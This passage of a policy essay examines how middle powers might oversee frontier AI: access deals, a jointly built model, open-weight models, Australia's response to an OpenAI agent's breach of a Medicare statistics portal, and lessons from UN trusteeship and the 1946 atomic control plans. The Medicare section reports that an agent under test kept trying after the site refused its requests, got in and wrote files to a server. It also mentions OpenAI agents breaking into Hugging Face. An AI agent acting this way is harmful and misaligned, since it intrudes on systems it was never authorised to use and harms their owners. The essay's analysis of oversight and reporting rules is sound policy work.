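These events make access and independence, two of the five tests of stewardship, harder to pass. The access ENISA negotiated is meant for finding flaws in European software. It doesn't entitle anyone to see Anthropic's internal test results or to study how Mythos behaves when someone tries to misuse it, so an agency could use the model every day and still be unable to say how dangerous it is.

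Daily use also creates dependence. Suppose that hospitals across Germany use Mythos to find security flaws before criminals do, and the European Commission then considers taking Anthropic's models off the market because the company has hidden a serious incident. The hospitals would lose their best defence just as the Commission was warning them of a new danger, while criminals could keep using a stolen or foreign model. Hospital directors would therefore ask the Commission to wait.

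So far, dependence hasn't kept the Commission from challenging Anthropic. It demanded information from the company in October, a month after ENISA received Mythos 5, and by December it was reportedly planning formal proceedings. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had said in July that European law was "not up for negotiation", though he also looked forward to more talks about access. But ENISA had only just started using the model, and it also had OpenAI's models. The temptation to be lenient with a supplier would be greater after several years of relying on it alone.

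The June order also reveals a weakness in the Commission's legal right to examine models. If the Commission demanded access to a model that the Commerce Department had forbidden foreigners to use, the developer would have to disobey one of them. An American company would probably obey Washington, which has power over its staff and data centres, and pay the European fine. Chatham House adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence all countries, including the United States, would need in a crisis.

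### Leicht's case for giving up on development

These events would not surprise Anton Leicht, who advises middle powers to stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models and to work instead on getting access to AI and using it safely.

Leicht argues that the United Nations can't impose anything on a major power that refuses, and that no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He credits the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI with admitting, in one paper, what real pressure would take. As he describes it, middle powers would have to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He thinks no coalition would hold together behind such a plan, because each member would gain so much by deserting.

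He also thinks trying does harm. American opponents can dismiss safety rules as a European import, which weakens campaigners in the one country that could pass effective rules. A government that uses its limited influence to protect the whole world also has less left to protect its own citizens, and ministers stop listening to advisers who recommend doing so.

He would have these advisers concentrate on defence and the economy. Criminals may target rich middle powers early, because their citizens have money and their governments are badly prepared. If AI replaces workers in Lyon and the profits go to California, the French government will find those profits harder to tax than the American government would. Both problems exist whether or not anyone makes frontier models safer, and a single country can start working on them without American permission.

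### Deals for access

In an essay on importing AI, Leicht proposes "compute for access" agreements, in which a government helps an American developer build data centres on its territory in return for a guaranteed supply of frontier AI for its ministries and companies. Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a similar trade of support for guaranteed access.

Leicht divides the danger for importers into three levels. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can resist if it can switch to another supplier. It might ration its service when computing power is short, for instance to keep more for its own training runs, and domestic data centres would help importers in that case. In the worst case, the exporting country cuts the importer off completely. Leicht calls this a nuclear option because it would ruin the exporter's reputation and its companies' business. He suggests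 keeping a developer that is somewhat behind the frontier, such as Mistral, as a joint reserve for European allies.

The June order partly tests this reasoning. Washington cut off foreign users from two models but not from all American AI, and neither Anthropic's business nor the country's exports collapsed. A brief, limited cut-off therefore harms the exporter less than Leicht's comparison suggests, and a government may be more willing to try one. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used the episode as a warning about relying on American technology.

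A contract with Anthropic would not have helped, because the company was obeying the US government. A guarantee would be worth little unless it bound that government too. Leicht wants agreements that governments back, but the closest example he gives, a technology agreement between Britain and the United States, had stalled by the time he wrote. Moving the servers to Norway or Japan wouldn't solve the problem either, because Lutnick's order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States.

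The most convincing reply to Leicht from those who want influence over development is that safe deployment can't protect anyone from an accident during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test, and no rule about how Norwegian hospitals use AI could have prevented it. Another reply, which Leicht reports and rejects, is that agreements with no force today give governments something to build on once the public is alarmed. The September call showed that governments had become more willing to act after the summer's incidents, but the United States and China did not join, as Leicht would have predicted.

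The two aims conflict less if a government asks for both in the same negotiation. A country that offers land and electricity for a data centre could demand that its own safety institute receive each new model before release. The developer needs the data centre for years, so the country would keep some bargaining power after signing. The main danger is a deal that promises political support in advance, because the government can't then threaten opposition later.

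### The cost of a jointly built model

Middle powers could escape this dependence by building a frontier model together. The European Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Capability club* and a proposal from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, both suggest approaches like this.

American developers now build data centres that use a gigawatt of electricity or more. A one-gigawatt centre would cost roughly $44 billion over four years, after which its chips would be out of date. Ten countries sharing the cost equally would each pay about $1.1 billion a year. The estimate assumes that one AI chip, with its share of the building, cooling and network, costs $55,000 and uses 1.5 kilowatts. A gigawatt would then run about 670,000 chips, which would cost $37 billion. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour would add $700 million a year, and a thousand staff at $1 million each would add $1 billion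 a year.

This data centre could reach Schwab and colleagues' threshold of 10²⁶ operations in less than two days, so the members would probably stop being middle powers under the paper's definition in the first week. In about three months it could do 50 times as many operations, which would use about $2.7 billion of the budget. Most of the rest would go on experiments, failed attempts and serving users.

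Staying at the frontier would cost much more than reaching it. If the leading developers double their capacity every year, the coalition would need two gigawatts in the second year, four in the third and eight in the fourth to keep pace, raising its four-year bill to about $310 billion. All these inputs are assumptions, and a different price per chip would change the total by tens of billions. But five American companies may together spend more than twice that total in 2026 alone, and they can pay for much of it from existing revenue.

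Leicht thinks the idea will fail mainly because of money. He points out that the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China promise to match the capacity the United States had a year earlier. He also expects a failing project to survive too long, because ministers would be reluctant to admit the waste and would keep waiting another year. In the meantime, they might make their own officials and companies use a worse product so that the project has customers.

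These are good objections to a plan for catching up with OpenAI, but they are weaker against a smaller laboratory meant to train experts and provide a fallback if access is cut off again. Leicht would give Mistral a role close to this. Such a laboratory would still have to buy American-designed chips, which the US government could refuse to license. The members would also become developers, and they might judge their own model more leniently than a rival's.

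### Whether an open-weight model would do

Anyone can already download a fairly good model for free, and no government can switch off a copy running on a country's own computers. Leicht puts these open-weight models about a generation behind the frontier. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, though it did not say whether those models would be open-weight.

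A lag of several months matters little for most work, such as summarising letters or translating forms in a ministry, but it can matter a great deal in cyber defence. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released a little over two months earlier, could not. A bank that tested its defences with the older model would have concluded that they held, even though an attacker with the newer one might have got in.

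Countries without access to the best models still get some protection from countries that have it. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a web browser and the browser's maker fixes it, users in Nairobi receive the same update as users in New York. These updates don't protect custom software made for a Kenyan hospital, which nobody in Project Glasswing is likely to scan. The hospital could scan it with an open-weight model and find many of the simpler flaws.

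The supply of open-weight models may not last, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones and could stop once other countries had come to rely on them. A country could keep the copies it has, but they would fall further behind the newest models every month. Open-weight models are also a poor substitute for access to restricted models when the aim is oversight. AISI could examine Kimi K3 without anyone's permission, but it learned almost nothing from this about what Mythos 5.1 can do.

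## Australia's response to an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model entered an Australian government website without permission. The Australian government didn't find out for almost three months, whereas foreign users of Claude Fable 5 knew at once when the US government cut them off on 12 June. Most states that want to oversee frontier models are worried about harm that might happen. Australia could demand answers as a victim, but only after OpenAI had told it about the breach.

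### From the breach to the announcement

The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Researchers use it to look up statistics such as Medicare spending. During an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent kept trying and got in. This happened on 18 June in California, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

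OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because Hugging Face detected a different attack, on its own systems, in July. OpenAI then searched the records of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these events in order, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. On 10 September OpenAI reported its own model's intrusion by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* asks people who find a weakness to report it as soon as possible, but does not allow them to test the agency's systems.

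| Event | Date in Australia | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff read the email in a daily check | 11 September | 84 |
| Testers confirm the weakness; the agency alerts the Australian Signals Directorate | 15 September | 88 |
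| The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, learns of it | 17 September | 90 |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 19 September | 92 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* gives the date for Gallagher, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports the alert to the Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

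Albanese said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company took "way too long" to inform the government, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He also called the way it did so unacceptable. Both complaints are fair, but the government was slow too. Its staff took nine days to tell his office, and Services Australia doesn't seem to have noticed the intrusion before OpenAI wrote. Hugging Face's experience shows that a victim can sometimes find an intruder without the developer's help.

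### What the agent reached

Albanese said the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, Says Australian PM Albanese*. In its email, OpenAI listed parts of internal program files and settings, a list of files, and a small test file the model had created. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or passwords. The government has also said it doesn't believe the agent saw personal information.

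Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That is reasonable for the data, since the portal holds statistics and some of what the agent took later became public. The agent's conduct is more worrying. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, told The New York Times that this might be the first time an agent had decided on its own to hack a government.

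It is less clear what OpenAI's models did on other Australian sites. Marles said visits to three of them, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, looked "entirely normal" and involved only public information. But according to Information Age's timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. Marles may be right that the agent obtained only public information there, but trying to get non-public data is not normal use. OpenAI has since notified the government about a sixth site, according to *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on Guardian reporting.

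Outsiders can't easily settle these points. The government has published the recommendations of its review but not the findings, and only OpenAI has the full record of what its agents were doing and why.

### Criminal and privacy law

Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is also disputed. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, whereas the Associated Press reported that this was unclear. Under Australia's Criminal Code, accessing restricted data without authorisation is an offence only if the person charged intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. A court can't convict an agent, so prosecutors would have to show that the company or someone in it had that intention and knowledge.

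The Australian Federal Police never tested the question, telling a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This is a weak reason, since the prime minister had described the breach to the world's press and any of the agencies involved could have reported it. More likely, ministers preferred changing the law to pursuing a doubtful case over a few statistical files, though none has said so.

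Privacy law was even less useful because it protects personal information, and the agent apparently took none. Even if the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia, as their holder, would have had the main duty to notify people. A separate proposal would let the agency force outside organisations to disclose a breach quickly, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. But the proposal concerns breaches that expose government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers, so it wouldn't have covered this one.

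### The hearing in Sydney

Parliament got more out of OpenAI than the police did. On 6 October, a joint committee on AI questioned the company in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). There is no public sign that the committee tried to summon him, and it would have struggled to enforce a summons against someone in California.

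Kwon apologised and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that in future the company would notify those affected immediately and update them regularly. It would also review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor new models more closely during training. These promises address the failures, but they aren't legally binding, and the committee has no way to check what happens in OpenAI's training runs.

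Other statements by OpenAI and Anthropic may matter more. Both companies acknowledged that they were free to decide whether to report such a breach, and both said they would welcome a law requiring them to report it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This will make it awkward for either company to lobby against such a law. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Orr had an incentive to embarrass a competitor, but he also gave legislators a standard that a leading developer says it can meet.

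OpenAI had commercial reasons to send a senior executive. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the AI industry sees Australia as a good place for data centres because of its land and renewable energy, but faces local opposition. In an August survey that Pearlman cites, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. A country less important to OpenAI's plans might have received only the email, even though it would have had the same right to an explanation.

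Parliament also used its power over Australia's own ministers. After a request from Senator Fatima Payman, Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November. OpenAI had already said it learned of the breach in August, and the correspondence showed that its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The pages also gave the public evidence of the government's delays.

### Procurement and the AI Safety Institute

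Australia could have refused to buy OpenAI's services until the company accepted a notification deadline in its contracts. The government has not announced any such step. It could probably have managed without those services, because the Department of Home Affairs has told agencies that they don't need the most advanced frontier models to stay protected (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). The government has also refused frontier AI companies a copyright exemption that would have let them train models on Australian works without a licence. But it wants their investment, and Marles argued in November that Australia must engage with these companies to have any say over the technology.

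The Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email, at about the same time as the prime minister's office. It helped with the government's review, alongside the Signals Directorate and other agencies. It has not published any test of the model that entered the portal. The model was internal to OpenAI, so the institute could not have bought access to it or downloaded it, and would have needed OpenAI's consent to examine it.

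### The review and the planned law

The government ordered its review on the day the prime minister announced the breach. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet told the reviewers to consider what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations.

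He told reporters that these included "mandatory AI company reporting", but the third recommendation is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. Albanese has gone further than the reviewers by promising a law, but the government doesn't plan to introduce the bill until 2027. By early December OpenAI had paid no penalty, and ministers did not expect it to face one.

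The government is considering six duties for AI companies, according to UA.News. Companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, give independent evaluators access, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce the law with what Albanese called "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The first duty is important because it covers development, and the model that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale. Lawyers are still arguing over whether European law applies to such models before they escape.

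The reviewers also proposed that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which was the main obstacle in the Medicare case, but would instead argue about which steps were reasonable. OpenAI could say that nobody had foreseen an agent breaking into a statistics site, but developers could not use that defence for incidents after the summer of 2026.

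### What a notification deadline would have changed

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team documented the breach after 54 days, the company emailed the government 29 days later, and the government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline that started when the company discovered the breach would have shortened only the 29-day delay.

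Australia already has such a deadline for reporting ransom payments. Under the Cyber Security Act 2024, businesses with an annual turnover of at least A$3 million must report a payment to the government within 72 hours, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026). If the same limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, the company would have had to report the breach by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline might have been earlier still, because its security team knew of the breach by 12 August and may have known sooner.

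Those 26 days mattered because criminals could also have found the weakness, which was still there when Services Australia's testers looked for it in September. According to the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, AI has cut the usual time between the discovery of a weakness and its first use in an attack from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Earlier notice could also have let Marles ask Altman about the breach in person when they met, about a week before OpenAI's email arrived. With a 72-hour deadline and the same nine days of internal delay, the prime minister's office would have known by 24 August.

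A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a reason not to look for breaches. The Australian government expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, which would weaken that incentive. Requiring developers to monitor their agents while they run would do more. If OpenAI had noticed the breach on the day it happened, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell Services Australia by 22 June.

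The government would also have to decide which events companies must report. A duty limited to serious incidents, like the European one, might not have covered the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor. The Australian review suggests including misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against the developer's intentions. That would cover the breach, but it could also cover thousands of harmless oddities in company tests. The government might struggle to handle that many reports, given that Services Australia took a day and a half to read one email. A workable rule might require companies to report within 72 hours whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, however little it takes, and let them summarise lesser misbehaviour every few months.

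The reports would have to go to an office that is staffed around the clock and can alert ministers the same day. The law would also have to be enforceable against the company. OpenAI has customers in Australia and wants more, so the threat of a fine would give it a reason to comply. A developer that did no business there could ignore the deadline, and Australia would again depend on its own security staff to detect the intruder.

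## United Nations trusteeship and the 1946 plans for atomic energy

Australia had no outside body to complain to about the Medicare breach, so it depended on OpenAI to explain itself. In 1954 the people of the Marshall Islands could petition the United Nations about the hydrogen bombs that the United States, which governed the islands as a trustee, was testing there. In 1946 the United States had proposed that an international authority take over the most dangerous atomic work in every country. The trusteeship protected the islanders poorly, and the atomic authority was never created, but both bear on whether anyone could hold frontier AI in trust.

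### How trusteeship worked

The United Nations created the trusteeship system in 1945 for territories that did not govern themselves. The system's first aim, under Chapter XII of the UN Charter, is international peace and security, and its second is the advancement of the inhabitants towards self-government or independence. According to the United Nations' *International Trusteeship System*, eleven territories entered the system, all of them former colonies of Germany or Italy.

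The inhabitants of a trust territory were the beneficiaries of the trusteeship agreement but not parties to it. The "states directly concerned" settled the terms, and the General Assembly normally approved them. The trustee could be one state, several states or the United Nations itself. Under Chapter XIII, it had to report every year by answering a questionnaire on the territory's political, economic, social and educational progress. A Trusteeship Council examined the reports, accepted petitions and sent visitors at times agreed with the trustee. The Council's seats were divided equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not.

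The UN Security Council's *Trusteeship Agreement for the Former Japanese Mandated Islands* (1947) covered the Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan in the Second World War. It made them a "strategic area", which put them under the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The agreement allowed the United States to build bases and station troops there, and required it to protect the inhabitants' health and protect them against the loss of their land. But the United States could close areas for security reasons and decide how far the rules on reports, petitions and visits applied in those areas. Nobody could change or end the agreement without American consent.

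American officials had drafted these terms, so the trustee had in effect set its own powers and duties. Nobody appears to have consulted the islanders. Some middle powers took part in the discussion, but mostly in a limited role. The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 2 April 1947* (1947) records that the Council invited India and New Zealand to speak without a vote, and agreed to hear Canada, the Netherlands and the Philippines if they asked.

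The arrangement lasted until 1994, when the Security Council ended it for Palau, the last trust territory. Palau's voters had already chosen a new relationship with the United States.

### The Marshall Islanders' petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached inhabited islands. Eleven Marshallese leaders and 100 other islanders signed a complaint dated 20 April, which appears in the US Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). They reported burns, nausea, hair loss and low blood counts among the people of the atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. The people of Rongelap had not known to stop drinking the water after radioactive dust settled on it.

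The petitioners were careful to say they did not reject American rule, which they called "by far the most agreeable one in our memory". Several of them worked for the administration they were complaining about. Dwight Heine, who travelled to New York to speak for them, was its superintendent of schools.

The Marshallese petitioners asked first for the nuclear tests to stop immediately. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world and could not take place elsewhere, they wanted the United States to move people to safety beforehand, teach them how to protect themselves, pay for lost land and homes, and train local medical staff. The Trusteeship Council voted on three responses in July. *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, a State Department memorandum by Gerig, gives the vote counts.

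| Sponsor | What the draft said | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | The United States should stop testing hydrogen bombs in the territory | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| India | Testing should stop until the International Court of Justice had given an opinion on its legality | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Belgium, France and Britain | Testing could continue if the United States thought it necessary, with precautions | 9 | 3 | 0 |

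The Council therefore endorsed the islanders' fallback requests and left the main decision to the trustee. The resolution that passed recommended that any further tests include the precautions the petitioners had asked for, as a British minister explained in Hansard (1954). The United States resumed testing in the territory in 1956 and continued until August 1958. Many people from Bikini and Rongelap still live in exile. American officials had promised that no one relocated because of the tests would lose money, but a claims tribunal set up in 1988 ran out of funds.

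All six trustees on the Council voted against India's proposal. Even if the other six members had supported it, the vote would have tied, and the Council needed a majority to act. Because the trustees held half of the seats, they could block any criticism of one another.

Australia, Belgium and New Zealand, which many scholars would now call middle powers, all voted with the United States. A State Department report described the Belgian, British and French representatives as "of great assistance". India behaved more like an independent overseer, since it wanted a court to decide whether a trustee with a duty to protect people's health could test hydrogen bombs near them. India administered no trust territory, so it had no similar record to defend.

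The right to petition still had some value, because it forced the United States to answer in public and got the islanders' proposed precautions into a UN resolution. A Kenyan harmed by an American AI model has no comparable right today. But the islanders' case shows that a hearing achieves little when those holding it can't stop the trustee and many of them depend on the trustee.

### Bain's objection to trusteeship

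William Bain's *The idea of trusteeship in international society* examines trusteeship from the British East India Company to the United Nations. He argues that trusteeship presupposes people who can't direct their own affairs without harming themselves, and a supposedly wiser ruler who governs for their good and teaches them how to live. On this view, inequality is part of the idea of trusteeship, so a kinder or more competent trustee would not remove it.

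Bain's book *Between Anarchy and Society* concludes that trusteeship is "imperial by nature" (quoted in Lang's 2004 review of the book). Bain extended the argument to modern missions in *In Praise of Folly* (2006). He argues that supporters of these missions want to protect human rights, but do so by suspending the principle that nobody should be coerced without their consent.

The Marshallese petition supports Bain, because the islanders could plainly judge for themselves. They understood the danger, proposed sensible precautions and even considered that the tests might be necessary for the rest of the world, but the trustee still decided for them.

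*Trusteeship and the concept of freedom* (2007) defends the UN administrations in Kosovo and East Timor on the grounds that a modern trusteeship aims to expand freedom. This defence answers the charge that trustees want to rule for ever, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a trustee and its beneficiaries disagree about what freedom requires.

Another defence is that accountability can limit a trustee's power. Vogel (2006), reviewing Richard Caplan's *International Governance of War-Torn Territories*, describes the use of ombudspersons, independent officials who investigate complaints against an administration. They can hold it to standards of conduct without taking away the powers it needs. However, Caplan also finds that international administrators answer to the governments that appointed and paid them, not to the people they govern. The Trusteeship Council had the same fault.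 Accountability would answer more of Bain's objection if the beneficiaries could impose consequences the trustee feared, such as replacing it.

A trustee for frontier AI would hold a technology rather than govern a population, so it would not have to claim that Kenyans or Norwegians can't run their own countries. But it would make a similar claim if it decided, without asking them, which risks they should accept in return for a model's benefits. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide for the patients whether that chance is worth taking.

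### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to plan for the control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) argued that inspecting each country's atomic industry would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess which use a government intended.

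The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control all dangerous activities, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. An inspector who found a government running an enrichment plant would not need to establish its purpose, because the plant itself would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country that seized the plants on its territory would need time to make bombs, and other countries would have plants on their own territory that they could use in response.

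The division between safe and dangerous work depended partly on denaturing, or mixing nuclear fuel with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb. Less than two weeks after the report came out, the State Department announced in a press statement, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), that scientists from the bomb project had met to consider how much safety denaturing offered. They concluded that it would help but could not be the only protection.

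The plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, where Oppenheimer had led the design of the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His proposal kept international control of dangerous activities and a right to inspect, but added penalties for violations. No permanent member of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could veto its own punishment.

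The order of steps favoured the United States, which would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working and the penalties were in place. Other countries would have to open their mines and laboratories to the authority before then. About two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, then work out controls. He also refused to give up the veto, since the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations. Soviet officials later objected that international ownership and inspection would let foreigners interfere in their economy. An authority with a Western majority could, for example,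 decide how many nuclear power stations the Soviet Union was allowed.

On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is weaker than the agency the American plan proposed because it inspects nuclear plants but does not own them.

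### Why the plan failed

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports one explanation for the plan's failure from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American superiority permanent. The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty, even when doing so would benefit everyone. One lesson of Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) is that agreements with dictatorships are especially hard and can fail even when the negotiators act in good faith.

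A fourth possible cause is that Baruch turned a cooperative scheme into one with penalties and provoked a dispute over the veto. The veto probably mattered less than both sides suggested, because punishing the Soviet Union for building a bomb would have meant a serious risk of war under any voting rules. Even under the original report, Stalin would have had to accept foreign control of his atomic industry while the United States still had bombs, and he had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb quickly. Better diplomacy might have kept the talks friendlier, but I doubt it would have changed his answer.

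The Americans' commitment was uncertain too. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1944 to 1951 and conclude that a frightening technology can lead to broad support for radical schemes, but that it may be weak or cynical support. The ten votes in December 1946 fit that description, since the countries that cast them had not yet given anything up.

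### Who could put frontier AI in trust

Several writers have applied the 1946 plans to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced models and share access to them. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) explicitly revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

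The United Nations could not apply its existing trusteeship rules to frontier AI, because they cover only territories and exclude any that have become UN members. The Charter allowed states to place territories under trusteeship voluntarily, but none did. Every trust territory came from a country that had lost a war. The United States and China have suffered no such defeat, and both can veto a Security Council resolution to take away their companies' models.

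A new treaty would also have to deal with private owners, because OpenAI and Anthropic own their models, whereas the American government owned its atomic bombs in 1946. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that international organisations are often poorly suited to direct participation by companies, and often strongly opposed to it. The US government would therefore have to take legal control of the models before it could hand them to anyone else. Its order to Anthropic in June suggests that it might be willing to take control, but it used the order to keep foreigners out.

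### Whether the possessors would give up control

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and it asked the Soviet Union to give up the chance of getting one. Today both the United States and China have advanced AI, which could make an exchange more balanced, but each would want the other to open its laboratories first. If the United States offered to hand over its best model only after inspectors had checked every Chinese data centre, China would have the same complaint as Gromyko. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals can't be expected to see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

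The two governments could move in small matching steps, for example by each giving an authority access to one data centre a month. This would reduce the advantage of going second, but each government would still have to believe that the other had declared all its data centres. Neither has accepted even a routine inspection.

### Separating dangerous work from safe work

The 1946 plan was meant to control specific machinery, such as uranium enrichment plants, that a hospital doesn't need in order to treat cancer with radioactive material. With AI, the same model can do both safe and dangerous work, as Claude Mythos showed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this dual-use problem might prevent their collaborative from distributing useful models widely.

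An authority could instead own every data centre able to train a frontier model and let companies run smaller models freely. This would resemble the Acheson-Lilienthal rule, because any undeclared data centre above a certain size would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But many data centres of that size are used mostly to answer customers' questions, so the authority would end up owning much of an ordinary industry.

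The safeguards on a model roughly correspond to denaturing but are easier to undo. Recovering bomb material from denatured fuel could require a large, visible plant. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far less computing power than building it, and the work can look like any other use of a data centre.

### Weights that anyone can copy

The comparison is weakest on copying. The United States would have lost any plutonium it gave the authority, whereas OpenAI could hand over the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra and keep a perfect copy. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the total with a factory's records, but they can't show that no other copy of a file exists.

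Some of what the 1946 plan sought to control was information, and Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants warned that passing on even theoretical knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb project. A rival with that knowledge would still have needed uranium, factories and several years. Someone who stole model weights, by contrast, would need only enough chips to run the finished model. Spreading an authority's data centres around the world, as the 1946 plan did with atomic plants, could therefore make theft easier and give other countries little warning.

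*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* also describes Toby Ord's argument that secrecy would not hold rivals back for long, because the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even under security as strict as at Los Alamos.

An authority would do better to control chips, which it can count and which come from few suppliers. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which many companies and some criminals could afford. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold and taking over smaller data centres, or accept that its control over any particular ability would last only a few years.

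### Where a middle power could stand

Canada had a seat on the UN Atomic Energy Commission even when it was not on the Security Council, because it had taken part in the wartime atomic project and had uranium. The Netherlands could claim a place in an AI authority on similar grounds, since making advanced chips depends on Dutch machines. Other middle powers could host the authority's data centres, supply its staff or sit on its governing board.

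The votes of 1946 and 1954 are grounds for some caution about that last role. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the Netherlands were among the ten states that supported the American plan in 1946, but their support could not make up for the Soviet Union's abstention. On the Trusteeship Council in 1954, middle powers had a chance to criticise a trustee, and most protected it. An AI authority would need a board on which the countries that own the models, and their closest dependants, could not block an unwelcome finding. The board should also reserve seats for countries such as Kenya that use the models without building them. The United States and China would have little reason to agree to such a board, though they might tolerate one that could publish findings but not issue orders.

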